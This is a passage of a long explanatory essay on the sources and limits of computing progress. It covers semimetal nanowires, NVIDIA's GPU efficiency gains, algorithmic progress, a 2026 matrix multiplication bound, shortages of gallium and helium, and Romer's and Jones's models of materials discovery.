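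The best niobium phosphide film sat on 4 nm of niobium, under a cap of 3–4 nm of silicon nitride, so the compound made up only about a sixth of the stack. A thinner niobium layer strained the film and raised its resistivity. With the niobium counted as part of the conductor, the thinnest stack was 5.5 nm thick and had a resistivity of 51 µΩ·cm. Soulié and colleagues cite 25.5 µΩ·cm for a 5 nm film of a copper–magnesium compound, and they doubt that even this one is usable, because it reacts with silicon dioxide. Niobium phosphide's advantage is therefore limited to extremely thin layers.

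The next step was to cut the films into wires, and in November 2026 a Stanford-led team reported in *Nature* that it had made ribbons 5–6 nm wide and about 1.5 nm thick. Gibson reports that their resistivity fell further as they got narrower, and at the smallest sizes they conducted better than copper at room temperature. SciTechDaily's *Stanford Scientists Discover a Material That Could Revolutionize Computer Chips* (2026) explains that current flows along the edges as well as the surfaces. An electron's direction there is tied to its spin, a magnetic property, which makes it less likely to bounce backwards. Rough edges and oxidation had surprisingly little effect. The team used standard manufacturing techniques, but the paper's first author, Haotian Su, said cutting such narrow ribbons took "substantial fabrication effort".

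Wogan (2026), in *Semimetal nanoribbons become better electrical conductors as they get thinner*, says the ribbons could outperform copper in future chips. The comparison favours the ribbons only when the copper is equally thin, and no manufacturer plans wires that thin. A ribbon has a cross-section of about 8 square nanometres. The wires in the 2035 roadmap are 6 nm wide and 12 nm deep, with a cross-section of 72 square nanometres. A metal that filled the larger wire would have a lower resistance than the ribbon if its resistivity was less than about nine times the ribbon's. Making the niobium phosphide ribbons thicker doesn't solve this, because their interior conducts poorly.

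The *ρ*₀*λ* ranking assumes that surfaces can only hinder conduction, so it does not apply to surface-conducting compounds, but these have been demonstrated only in the laboratory. Xiangjin Wu, a co-author of the film study, told SciTechDaily that materials of this class must become "even better conductors" before the industry will adopt them, and the group is testing others. Improvement may be possible, since Khan and colleagues cite crystals of a related compound, niobium arsenide, with a resistivity of about 2 µΩ·cm, nearly as low as that of bulk copper. However, those crystals were about 250 nm thick, and crystalline films of this kind typically need more than 600 °C to grow. *Accelerated Discovery of Topological Conductors for Nanoscale Interconnects* (2025) describes a way to search for other such compounds by computer.

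Any new wire would also have to last ten years at up to 135 °C, the usual requirement for commercial chips. Ruthenium has met the ten-year standard in test structures, while Soulié and colleagues considered the reliability of topological semimetals still uncertain.

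## Gains from chip design and software since 2012

NVIDIA's best chip of 2022 did AI calculations about a thousand times as fast as its best chip of 2012, even though transistors were shrinking more slowly and the wires connecting them were getting worse. Bill Dally, the company's chief scientist, attributes only a small part of that gain to better manufacturing.

### NVIDIA's thousandfold gain

In *Hardware for Deep Learning*, Dally (2023) charted the peak speed of NVIDIA's graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do thousands of simple calculations at once. Peak speed rose from 3.94 trillion operations a second on the K20X in 2012 to 4,000 trillion on the H100 in 2022. Dally listed four sources of the gain, whose factors multiply to 1,000. The shares below are based on how many doublings each source contributed.

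| Source | Gain | Doublings | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 16-fold | 4.0 | 40% |
| More complex instructions | 12.5-fold | 3.6 | 37% |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5-fold | 1.3 | 13% |
| Skipping zeros | 2-fold | 1.0 | 10% |

Manufacturing's 13% share is far below the two-thirds that Magee estimated for materials and processes from 1965 to 2005, partly because manufacturing gains slowed down. A 2.5-fold gain in ten years is less than 10% a year, compared with 34% in Magee's estimate.

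The breakdown covers only peak speed on AI calculations, so a weather model that needs 64-bit arithmetic gained much less. It also leaves out electrical power, which rose from 235 watts for the K20X to 700 watts for the H100. And 12.5 is exactly 1,000 divided by the product of the other three factors, so Dally may have calculated it as a remainder, as Moore did with "cleverness".

### Shorter numbers

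NVIDIA designed the K20X for graphics and scientific computing, so it worked with numbers of 32 bits or more. Neural networks work nearly as well with much less precise numbers, which need far less circuitry.

A multiplier circuit works like long multiplication. To multiply the 4-bit numbers 1011 and 1101 (11 and 13), it multiplies every bit of one by every bit of the other, then adds the 4 × 4 = 16 one-bit products in shifted rows (11 + 44 + 88 = 143). Two 32-bit numbers need 32 × 32 = 1,024 one-bit products, 64 times as many.

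Dally's figures for chips of the "45 nm" generation fit this rule. Multiplying two 32-bit integers uses 3.1 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), about 16 times the 0.2 used for 8-bit integers, which are a quarter as long. Neural networks mostly multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total. This uses 4.6 picojoules in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, but 0.3 with an 8-bit multiplication and a 32-bit integer addition. The saving is about 15-fold, close to the factor of 16 in Dally's list.

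Newer chips use 4-bit numbers, which can take only 16 values. Dally (2026), in *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, a lecture in Singapore, explained two methods that make 16 values enough. One, called clipping, narrows the range that the values cover. Suppose the numbers in one layer of a network range from −0.8 to 0.8, but most are close to zero. Sixteen evenly spaced values covering the whole range are 0.107 apart. If the chip treats everything beyond ±0.2 as ±0.2, the values are only 0.027 apart, so it stores most numbers more accurately and a few large ones less accurately. With the best cut-off, four bits are almost as accurate as six.

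The other method gives each small group of numbers its own scale. NVIDIA's 4-bit format stores an 8-bit scale factor for every 16 numbers, so each number takes up 4.5 bits on average.

### Larger instructions and skipped zeros

Besides doing arithmetic, a processor uses energy to fetch and decode each instruction and to fetch the numbers involved. On a GPU, this overhead uses about 30 picojoules per instruction, however much arithmetic the instruction contains. NVIDIA therefore added instructions that do more arithmetic at once. The last two columns below are calculated from Dally's figures for 16-bit numbers.

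| Instruction | Multiply-and-add steps | Energy for arithmetic (pJ) | Total energy per step (pJ) | Overhead's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 1 | 1.5 | 31.5 | 95% |
| Four-term sum of products | 4 | 6 | 9 | 83% |
| Product of two 4 × 4 matrices | 64 | 110 | 2.2 | 21% |

The matrix instruction, which NVIDIA introduced in 2017, cuts the energy per step 14-fold. That makes Dally's factor of 12.5 plausible, even if it is just what was left after accounting for the other factors. Ordinary processors have much higher energy overheads than GPUs. Dally cites an ARM processor that uses 250 picojoules on an add instruction, though the addition itself needs only 0.032 picojoules.

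Skipping zeros, known as sparsity, helps because many of a network's weights, the numbers it learns in training, are close to zero. Dally recalls that attempts to exploit randomly scattered zeros failed for years because hardware works best on regular patterns. The successful method sets two of every four weights to zero, then retrains the network so that the others compensate. For example, the chip stores the weights (0.7, 0, 0, −0.4) as 0.7 and −0.4 with their positions, and does two multiplications instead of four. Networks without this pattern get no benefit, so for them the H100's peak is 2,000 trillion operations a second and the decade's gain was about 500-fold.

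### Which gains can be repeated

Most of these gains can't be repeated at the same size. The clearest case is overhead, which Dally puts at about 11% in current GPUs. Eliminating it would let a chip do only 12% more arithmetic for the same energy.

Smaller number formats can bring further gains, but not large ones. By the rule for multipliers, going from four bits to two would bring a gain of at most fourfold, and two bits can represent only four values. Dally expects formats well below four bits and mentions coding schemes that store a symbol in less than one bit on average. Such coding saves storage, but the chip still has to do the multiplications.

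A chip can also store each number as a logarithm. Multiplying two numbers then only requires adding their logarithms. In a 4-bit example, the worst rounding error is 9%, compared with 13% for floating-point numbers. Adding the numbers themselves becomes harder, though a chip can postpone most of the extra work until it has summed thousands of terms. Dally says logarithmic numbers haven't caught on because floating-point ones are almost as good.

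Skipping more zeros could double the speed again, provided that networks still work when only one weight in four is kept. Dally concedes that the next steps will be harder but thinks there is room for "a bunch of doublings". Designing a new GPU already takes about 3,000 person-years of work. In *Heeding Huang's Law*, NVIDIA's own account of the 2023 talk, Merritt writes that the previous generation of engineers could rely on transistors becoming smaller and faster, whereas each new processor now needs fresh inventions.

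### Packaging and memory in the newest chips

By 2026, Dally put the gain at 5,000-fold over twelve years, up to NVIDIA's Blackwell generation. Number formats contributed a factor of 32, manufacturing 3, sparsity 2 and a second piece of silicon 2, which leaves a factor of about 13 for complex instructions. Manufacturing still accounts for 13% of the doublings.

A lithography machine can print only a limited area in one exposure. Blackwell uses a fast link to join two pieces of silicon, each about as large as that limit allows, so that they work as one processor. Dally admits that counting them as one chip is "kind of" cheating. Manufacturers can add more pieces, but each costs about as much as the last, so the chip becomes faster without becoming much better value.

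NVIDIA's 2026 Rubin processor uses 4-bit numbers, like Blackwell, so it gains nothing from a shorter format and NVIDIA relied more on adding transistors. Rubin's highest quoted speed is 2.5 times Blackwell's, and it has about 1.6 times as many transistors (336 billion against 208 billion). The extra transistors could account for about half of the gain, measured in doublings.

Memory has become as important as arithmetic. A language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and the chip must reread the weights it uses for every token. Suppose a model uses 200 billion weights of four bits each, or 100 gigabytes. A chip that reads 8 terabytes a second, roughly Blackwell's rate, can read them 80 times a second, so it produces at most 80 tokens a second for one user. Those tokens use less than 1% of the chip's arithmetic capacity. Serving many users together helps because the chip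 can read each weight once and use it for all of them.

Moving data shorter distances also saves energy. According to Dally's 2023 figures, reading a 32-bit number from a small memory beside the arithmetic circuits takes 5 picojoules, while reading it from a separate memory chip takes 640. Designers therefore put stacks of memory chips, called high-bandwidth memory, in the same package as the processor. This kind of packaging is one reason Kressel expects computers to keep improving.

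Memory now accounts for 63% of AI chip component costs, up from 52% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI data quoted in Feedbagel's *HBM Memory Now Accounts for 63% of AI Chip Component Costs*. Epoch AI puts the share for the silicon that does the arithmetic at only 13–14%, so a better logic transistor affects only a small part of the cost. Materials remain as important, though, because memory chips also depend on advanced manufacturing.

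Arithmetic speed alone understates recent progress. Epoch AI's *AI chips* describes a new index that also counts memory and the links between chips. By this index, the world's capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold.

### Trends in price and energy

Epoch AI estimates that the price-performance of AI chips has grown 49% a year (90% confidence interval: 36% to 66%), doubling every 1.7 years. Shorter number formats do little to inflate this estimate, because Epoch AI multiplies each chip's speed by the number of bits in its format. A chip that does twice as many operations as another, on numbers half as long, gets the same score.

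Profit margins affect the figures too. At the end of 2025, Google's TPU v6e offered 5.9 times the performance per dollar of an H100, while NVIDIA's GB300 offered 2.3 times. But Epoch AI priced Google's chip at what Google paid its manufacturing partners and NVIDIA's at what customers paid NVIDIA. Some of the difference therefore comes from NVIDIA's profit rather than from materials or design.

The 40% yearly gain in energy efficiency applies to calculations with 16-bit numbers. The most efficient chip in Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) was Meta's MTIA, at up to 2.1 trillion operations a second per watt, compared with 1.4 trillion for the H100. Manufacturers claim much larger gains. Axios reported in March 2026 that Blackwell delivers up to 50 times the performance per watt of the H100's generation, and that NVIDIA expects a further gain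 of up to ten times from Rubin. Blackwell's peak speed is only five times the H100's, so a 50-fold gain must depend on tasks that suit the newer system.

Rahman found in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* that speed with 16-bit numbers grew by 36% a year. That is about a 22-fold gain over ten years, a small fraction of NVIDIA's thousandfold gain. Rahman attributes this steadier growth to more transistors, better manufacturing and specialised design, and counts optimised number formats and matrix circuits as additional gains.

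### Whether design only uses up the transistors that manufacturing supplies

Rahman's explanation suggests an objection to Dally's breakdown. Matrix circuits take up space on a chip, and designers could add them only because manufacturers kept supplying more transistors. On this view, the design gains are partly due to materials.

Transistor counts limit how much this could change the result. The K20X had 7.1 billion transistors and the H100 has 80 billion, about 11 times as many. Crediting manufacturing with the entire increase gives it 3.5 of the ten doublings, or 35%. This overstates manufacturing's share, because some of the extra transistors came from the H100's larger physical size. Even so, the share has fallen by more than half from the comparable figure for 1965 to 2005, which was 84% before Magee subtracted the contribution of design.

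Extra transistors also need power, so they are of limited use without better designs. The H100 draws three times as much power as the K20X, and manufacturing improved performance per watt about 2.5-fold. A larger K20X made with the newer manufacturing and drawing 700 watts would therefore have been only about seven times as fast as the original. The remaining factor of more than 100 required new designs. Changing from 32-bit to 4-bit numbers also allowed more multipliers to be built from the same number of transistors, because a 4-bit multiplier needs fewer of them.

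Design gains made the industry less dependent on manufacturing improvements for a decade, but much of that came from changes it can make only once, such as adopting shorter number formats and removing overhead. When designers have no shorter format to adopt and almost no overhead left to remove, a faster chip will need more transistors or transistors that use less energy. The objection that materials limit progress is therefore stronger as a forecast than as a description of the past decade.

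### Faster software on the same hardware

Better programs can speed up a computer without any change to its chips. In *There's Plenty of Room at the Top* (2020), Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues wrote several programs that multiply two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices and ran them on the same 18-core computer.

| Program | Running time | Speed relative to the first |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 25,552 s (7 hours) | 1 |
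| Java | 2,373 s | 11 |
| C | 542 s | 47 |
| C, using all 18 cores | 70 s | 366 |
| Reordered to reuse data in nearby memory | 3.8 s | 6,727 |
| Also using instructions that process several numbers at once | 0.41 s | 62,806 |

All the programs do the same 137 billion multiplications and additions. The fastest reaches about 40% of the machine's peak speed, so further tuning could make it at most 2.5 times as fast. The gain was so large because the first program wasted most of the machine's computing power, and a programmer can remove that waste only once.

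AI companies start with far better programs but still make them faster. Dally reports that six months of software work made the H100 2.5 to 3 times as fast on MLPerf, a standard set of AI speed tests.

### More efficient training

Unlike tuning, better training methods reduce the arithmetic needed to produce an AI model of a given ability. A widely cited estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) puts the reduction for language models at 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5-fold a year. Estimates from 2025 are higher, with wide margins of error. Aigazine reports central figures of three- to eightfold a year from Ho and colleagues and about tenfold a year from Scher.

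In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out where the 22,000-fold gain came from. They trained small language models with and without particular innovations and measured how much computing each version needed to reach the same accuracy. Most innovations reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of two. All of them together reduced it 7.9-fold, although multiplying the separate reductions would give 21.7-fold. Including published estimates for innovations they didn't test, the total reduction at small scale was still less than 100-fold.

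Most of the missing gain seems to come from methods that save more at larger scales. The main one is the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which replaced an older design called the LSTM. For either design, the error above an unavoidable minimum falls with training computation *C* roughly as

*E* = *aC*^(−*α*), so that *C* = (*a*/*E*)^(1/*α*).

The transformer has a larger *α* than the LSTM, so its advantage grows as the target error falls. Gundlach and colleagues found that an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a transformer to reach one level of error and 29 times as much to reach a lower one.

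When extrapolated to the scale of 2023, the software changes tested account for a 3,360-fold gain. The transformer contributes a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data contributes a further factor of 3.7. Together, these two changes make up 88% of the gain, measured in doublings. The extrapolation is long because the largest model in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, while leading language models have hundreds of billions or more.

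If this is right, algorithms would have improved much more slowly without better hardware and bigger budgets. Training budgets for notable models grew about fourfold a year, which could make a few scale-dependent inventions look like a steady stream of new ones. The history of deep learning fits this explanation. Dally points out that the main algorithms existed in the 1980s but weren't practical until GPUs were fast enough. He also estimates that the computing used to train a leading model rose ten-million-fold from 2012 to about 2024, with a factor of 5,000 coming from faster GPUs and a factor of 2,000 from running thousands of them together.

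*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes the same issue with a simple equation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) models a system's capability as

capability = *k* log *F* + *b*,

where *F* is the computation used in training. Its main estimates assume that better algorithms raise *b*, which helps equally at every scale. If they raise *k* instead, the same invention helps a company with a larger computing budget more.

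Computing progress could feed on itself if an AI system discovered better algorithms, but it might need more chips before anyone could benefit from them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms help only up to a level set by the available computation. In that case, even a large improvement in algorithms would bring only a limited gain until companies had built more computing capacity.

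### A proven limit on matrix multiplication

Most of the arithmetic in neural networks is matrix multiplication. The ordinary method uses *n*³ multiplications to multiply two *n* × *n* matrices. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. His method also works when the entries are blocks of a larger matrix, so each doubling of *n* increases the work sevenfold instead of eightfold. The total grows roughly as *n*^2.81, because log₂ 7 is about 2.81.

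The exponent of matrix multiplication is the lowest power of *n* that any method can approach. It can't be less than 2, because the answer contains *n*² numbers, and many researchers expected it to be exactly 2. Decades of work had brought the best known value down to about 2.371. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that methods can reach 9/4, or 2.25. In November it released a second proof, which shows that no method can do better, and stated that it had formalised the result in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes how the proof shows that a faster method would allow certain networks of calculations to be compressed repeatedly, below a size that they are known to need.

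OpenAI's October proof didn't give an explicit algorithm, but Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, constructed one. Its basic step obtains *c* + 2 products of polynomials from only *c* multiplications, in return for making the polynomials slightly longer. Repeating the step gives exponents as close as desired to

(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(*c* − 1)) / log(1 + 2/*c*).

With *c* = 10 this is 2.367, already below the old record. With *c* = 100 it is 2.261. For very large *c* the two logarithms approach 3/*c* and 2/*c*, so the result approaches 3/2 × 3/2 = 9/4. Larger constructions therefore bring ever smaller improvements, and OpenAI's November theorem shows that no other method can go lower.

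The limit is far from current practice. The theorem requires at least *n*^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions for every size *n*, which is about 67 million for the 4,096 × 4,096 matrices in the software example. The ordinary method needs 69 billion, and Strassen's, applied at every level, needs 14 billion. The theorem therefore leaves open a thousandfold saving over the ordinary method at this size, but provides no way to achieve it. Pass calls the new algorithm "galactic", meaning that its fixed overhead is so large that it has no practical use.

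The theorem also limits only the number of arithmetic operations, not how fast a chip performs them, and it leaves out data movement, which often matters more. It applies to exact multiplication of arbitrary matrices, whereas a neural network can use less precise numbers, skip zeros or adopt a design that needs fewer multiplications. AI produced both of OpenAI's proofs, so computing helped advance the theory of algorithms, but that advance hasn't yet made computers faster.

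## How many materials the elements can form

As the gains from design become harder to repeat, faster chips will depend more on better transistors and wires. According to the argument from finite elements, engineers must eventually run out of better materials for both. The obvious test is to count the possible materials, but even an enormous count doesn't measure how good the untested ones are.

### Which elements chips can use

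The periodic table has 118 known elements, and about 80 of them have at least one stable isotope, a form whose atoms don't decay. The rest are radioactive, and some last only a fraction of a second. Bismuth, which Peking University used in an experimental transistor, is radioactive, but its half-life is more than a billion times the age of the universe, so engineers can treat it as stable.

Fewer than 80 elements are usable. Helium and neon form almost no compounds, so factories can use them as gases but can't build anything from them. Whether other elements are usable depends on the job and on the state of manufacturing. Only a handful suited a gate insulator that had to touch silicon. Copper damages transistors if it reaches them, but it became usable for wiring once manufacturers learned to seal it in. Factories also routinely dope silicon with arsenic, even though it is poisonous.

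The US Geological Survey's graphic *Computer Chip Comparison* shows that chip technology used 12 elements in the 1980s, 16 in the 1990s, and more than 60 by the 2000s. The graphic doesn't list the elements, so the totals may include some that factories use but that don't end up in the finished chip.

If the count is roughly right, at most about 20 stable elements are still unused. The number in use rose fivefold in two or three decades and can rise by only another third, so adding elements is a nearly exhausted source of new materials. But transistor counts doubled about every two years through the 1980s and 1990s, when the industry used 12 to 16 elements, so fast progress didn't depend on adding more.

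### Shortages of gallium, germanium and helium

An element can be hard to buy without being scarce in nature. Gallium goes into lasers, LEDs and specialised chips for telecommunications and defence. According to *Gallium* (Schnebele, 2026), the world produced about 900 tonnes in 2025, 99% of it in China. The world's bauxite, the ore of aluminium, contains more than a million tonnes of gallium, or over 1,100 years of production at that rate.

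Much of this gallium would be too expensive to extract, since a tonne of bauxite contains only about 50 grams. Refineries recover gallium as a by-product of processing the ore, so the supply depends on how many install the equipment to recover it. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan stopped primary production between 2013 and 2016. China dominates production more because of its processing than its geology. USGS's *Production of Mineral Commodities and Geospatial Map of the Mineral Industries* (2026) finds that China's shares of world mineral reserves are much smaller than its share of gallium production.

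China banned exports of gallium and germanium to the United States in December 2024 and suspended the ban in November 2025. The suspension now runs until 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). A separate ban on sales to the US military remains, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

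The United States produces no primary gallium, yet its consumption did not fall, going from 18.7 tonnes in 2024 to an estimated 19 tonnes in 2025, according to Schnebele. The average import price rose by about 30%, from $439 to $580 a kilogram. Companies have since announced new projects in several countries. One plant under construction in Greece is due to supply a Japanese customer from the third quarter of 2027, according to Semiconductor Today's *Greece's METLEN signs second long-term commercial gallium supply agreement*.

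Singh's *Gallium and Germanium* (2026) explains that germanium also comes from ores mined for other metals. USGS's *Germanium* (2026) attributes 41% of US germanium imports to Belgium and 23% to China.

Helium comes closest to a physical shortage. Factories use it to carry heat away from wafers, and once they release it, it eventually escapes into space. *Helium and Rare Gases* (Goodin, 2026) puts world production at 190 million cubic metres in 2025. Geologists have identified about 40 billion cubic metres of helium resources, enough for roughly 210 years at that rate.

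The helium shortage of 2026 was instead caused by the war that the United States and Israel launched on Iran in late February. Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz and struck the gas facilities of Qatar, which had produced a third of the world's helium. Taiwan's chipmakers were badly exposed because Taiwan had bought nearly 88% of its imported rare gases from Qatar in 2025 (Hsiao (2026), in *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*). By July the United States had become the main helium supplier to Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang (2026), in *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*). In October the US government added helium to its list of critical materials, which makes more federal financing available to producers (St. John (2026), in *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors*).

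Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) reported in November that about 30% of the world's helium supply was still cut off and that chipmakers had no affordable substitute. But Sophia Hayes, a chemist at Washington University in St. Louis, had not heard of any company closing a plant.

Chips account for an estimated 10–15% of helium demand, according to Krugel (2026), in *Helium demand balloons as Mideast supplies deflate*. That is 19 to 29 million cubic metres a year, while countries other than Qatar produced about 127 million. Chipmakers can probably outbid many other buyers, including those who fill balloons.

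The helium supply will recover slowly, however, because helium is a by-product of the gas from Qatar's damaged units. *QatarEnergy's damaged facilities to be back online ahead of schedule* (Cabral, 2026) reports that Qatar's energy minister expects those units to restart by mid-2029.

War, export policy and a lack of processing plants caused these shortages, and more mines, plants and recycling can relieve them. The finite number of elements is a different kind of limit, because investment cannot increase it.

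### Romer's 330 billion recipes

In an essay on economic growth for Econlib, Paul Romer counted the possible materials made from four elements. With about 100 elements to choose from, he counted 100 × 99 × 98 × 97, or about 94 million, ways to pick four. Each element could contribute a whole number of parts from 1 to 10, and at least one had to contribute exactly 1. That allows 10⁴ − 9⁴ = 3,439 sets of proportions, which Romer rounded to 3,500. Multiplying the two gives about 330 billion recipes. If laboratories tested 1,000 a day, testing them all would take nearly a million years.

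This calculation counts every recipe 24 times. One of Romer's examples is a superconductor, a material that conducts electricity without resistance, made from yttrium, barium, copper and oxygen in the proportions 1:2:3:7. The calculation also counts copper, yttrium, barium and oxygen in the proportions 3:1:2:7, which is the same compound. Four elements can appear in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders, so the number of different recipes from *n* elements is

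3,439 × *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)(*n* − 3)/24.

The table applies this formula to Romer's 100 elements, to the 80 stable ones and to the numbers in the USGS graphic.

| Elements available | Ways to choose four | Recipes | Time at 1,000 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (1980s) | 495 | 1.7 million | 5 years |
| 16 (1990s) | 1,820 | 6.3 million | 17 years |
| 60 (2000s) | 487,635 | 1.7 billion | 4,600 years |
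| 80 (all stable elements) | 1,581,580 | 5.4 billion | 15,000 years |
| 100 (Romer's figure) | 3,921,225 | 13.5 billion | 37,000 years |

The correction removes 96% of Romer's total but doesn't change the conclusion, since nobody can run a laboratory programme for 15,000 years. The table shows that multiplying the number of elements by five multiplies the number of recipes by about a thousand. Going from 60 to 80 elements would only triple the number of recipes.

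The number of elements in each recipe matters even more. With 80 elements and the same rule for proportions, the roughly 60,000 two-element recipes would take two months to test, the 22 million three-element recipes would take 61 years, and the 984 billion five-element recipes would take 2.7 million years. Engineers could finish their lists of wiring metals and simple insulating oxides because they were choosing among pure elements and oxides of a single element, so those lists are poor evidence that more complicated materials are running out.

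The times also depend on Romer's rate of testing. A computer program that assessed a million recipes a day would get through 5.4 billion in 15 years, although someone would still have to make the promising ones.

Many of these recipes can't exist as compounds. Davies, Butler and colleagues (2016), in *Computational Screening of All Stoichiometric Inorganic Materials*, estimated how many four-element compounds are chemically plausible. They applied two rules to the more than one trillion possible combinations of 103 elements. First, the electric charges had to balance, as they do when one hafnium atom gives up four electrons and two oxygen atoms take two each. Second, the elements that gained electrons had to be the ones that attract them most strongly. About 10 billion combinations, roughly 1%, passed both rules.

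This total isn't directly comparable with Romer's because the two counts treat proportions differently. Testing all these compounds at 1,000 a day would still take about 27,000 years. The total may be too high, because a compound can satisfy both rules and still break down into simpler compounds. It also leaves out some useful materials. Metals share their electrons freely, so the charge rule doesn't suit compounds such as nickel aluminide, a candidate for wiring.

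### Structure, layers and defects

A recipe specifies which atoms a material contains but not how they are arranged. Carbon can be graphite, which is soft and conducts electricity, or diamond, which is hard and insulates. Some crystal forms of hafnium oxide respond much more strongly to an electric field than its ordinary form does. Romer acknowledged that the calculation left out differences in arrangement, along with temperature, pressure and recipes of more than four elements. In an interview in *A Few More Thoughts on 'Rational Optimism'* (Solman, 2010), he pointed out that carbohydrates and proteins consist largely of carbon, hydrogen and oxygen, so a few elements can form a vast number of molecules. He concluded that people will "never run out of important new things to discover".

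Layering multiplies the possibilities faster than adding elements does. Atomic layer deposition builds a film roughly one layer of atoms at a time, so a factory can change the material from one layer to the next. Ten layers, each either hafnium oxide or zirconium oxide, can form 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different stacks. With ten materials to choose from, ten layers can form 10¹⁰, or 10 billion, stacks, about as many as the plausible compounds Davies and colleagues counted.

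Romer's rule also excludes doped silicon, the most important material in computing, because doping replaces perhaps one silicon atom in 50,000, far outside proportions of 1 to 10. The positions of the foreign atoms also matter. A piece of silicon 20 nm long, 15 nm wide and 5 nm thick contains about 75,000 atoms, and there are about 2 × 10²² ways to place five foreign atoms among them.

But most of those arrangements would behave almost identically, and a few would make a worse transistor. Counting differences that have little effect on performance easily produces huge numbers.

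### Akerlof's objection

The economist George Akerlof raised this problem at one of Romer's early seminars, according to a story in Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*. Akerlof accepted that the number of combinations was huge but asked, "aren't most of them like chicken ice cream". (This is Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, not the Richard Jones who wrote *Moore's Law, past and future*.)

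The number of good recipes depends on how many requirements a material must meet. Suppose one recipe in ten meets any given requirement and the requirements are independent. Of 5.4 billion recipes, about 5,400 would meet six requirements, but only 54 would meet eight. With ten requirements, the expected number is about half a recipe. A gate insulator must meet at least five requirements, some of which conflict.

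### Jones's theorem

Jones worked out how much a search improves its best result as it goes on. The model treats every recipe as a trial with a random result, independent of the others. Let *F̄*(*x*) be the probability that a trial gives a result above *x*, and let *Z* be the best result of *K* trials. The best stays at or below *x* only if every trial does, so

Pr(*Z* ≤ *x*) = [1 − *F̄*(*x*)]^*K*.

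Now choose the *x* for which *F̄*(*x*) = *m*/*K*, where *m* is any fixed number. The best result is at or below this *x* exactly when *K* × *F̄*(*Z*) is at least *m*, which gives

Pr(*K* × *F̄*(*Z*) ≥ *m*) = (1 − *m*/*K*)^*K*,

and this approaches e^(−*m*) as *K* grows. The quantity *K* × *F̄*(*Z*) therefore settles into a fixed distribution with an average of 1. Put simply, after *K* trials the next one has a chance of about 1 in *K* of setting a record. Jones compares this to the weather. If temperatures follow no trend and days are independent, the chance that today is the hottest of *K* days is 1/*K*.

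The expected number of records in *K* trials is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*K*, which is about ln *K* + 0.58. The first 1,000 trials would produce seven or eight records, and all 5.4 billion would produce about 23. At Romer's pace, laboratories would find a third of the records on the first day and the rest over the next 15,000 years. Under Jones's assumptions, records become rarer at this rate regardless of how good the materials are.

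The size of the improvements depends on the tail of the distribution, meaning how fast the probability falls as results get better. Setting *K* × *F̄*(*Z*) to its average of 1 gives a typical value for the best result. An exponential tail, *F̄*(*x*) = e^(−*θx*), where *θ* sets how steeply it falls, gives

*Z* = ln *K*/*θ*.

Going from 1,000 trials to 5.4 billion raises ln *K* from 6.9 to 22.4, so the best result improves 3.2 times. A Pareto tail, *F̄*(*x*) = *x*^(−*β*), is heavier, meaning that outstanding results are less rare. It gives

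*Z* = *K*^(1/*β*).

With *β* equal to 2, running 5.4 million times as many trials multiplies the best result by the square root of 5.4 million, or about 2,300. If the property has a ceiling, the best result levels off just below it. The next table adds several other distributions that Jones discusses.

| Distribution of results | Best of 5.4 billion trials relative to best of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Bounded (evenly spread between 0 and 1) | 1.001 |
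| Gompertz (thinner than exponential) | 1.5 |
| Normal, centred on zero | 2.0 |
| Exponential | 3.2 |
| Pareto with exponent 10 | 4.7 |
| Lognormal (the logarithm follows a standard normal curve) | 24 |
| Pareto with exponent 2 | 2,300 |

The same list of 5.4 billion recipes can thus be nearly worthless or immensely valuable, depending on the tail of the distribution of the recipes' values, which Romer's count doesn't measure.

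### Which tail materials have

Some properties of materials have limits that finding more candidates won't change. A mirror can't reflect more light than reaches it, and a conventional transistor needs at least 60 millivolts to change its current tenfold, whatever it is made of.

Few materials seem to conduct electricity much better than copper. Silver, the best ordinary conductor at room temperature, conducts only about 6% better. In very narrow wires, the best pure metal should conduct about twice as well as copper, and researchers who also searched compounds of two metals found few that beat ruthenium.

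Superconductivity looks different. At the start of 1986, no known material superconducted above about 23 kelvins, or 23 degrees above absolute zero. A year later, the yttrium compound in Romer's example superconducted at about 93 kelvins. With an exponential tail, making the best result four times as good means raising the number of trials to its fourth power. Chemists who had tried 1,000 compounds would have needed to try a trillion, which they obviously didn't do. A heavy tail would explain the jump, but so would the discovery of a family of materials that earlier searches had largely missed.

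Jones looked for evidence in patents. In an earlier model, the economist Samuel Kortum assumed a Pareto tail, which made each record a large improvement, so a constant number of records each year could sustain steady economic growth. Consistent with this, US inventors received about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985. But the US patent office granted 390,000 in 2019, including those to foreign inventors. Jones notes that in Kortum's model this increase should have made economic growth eight times as fast, and nothing like that happened. He concludes that a thin tail fits better, in which the typical new idea brings only a small improvement.

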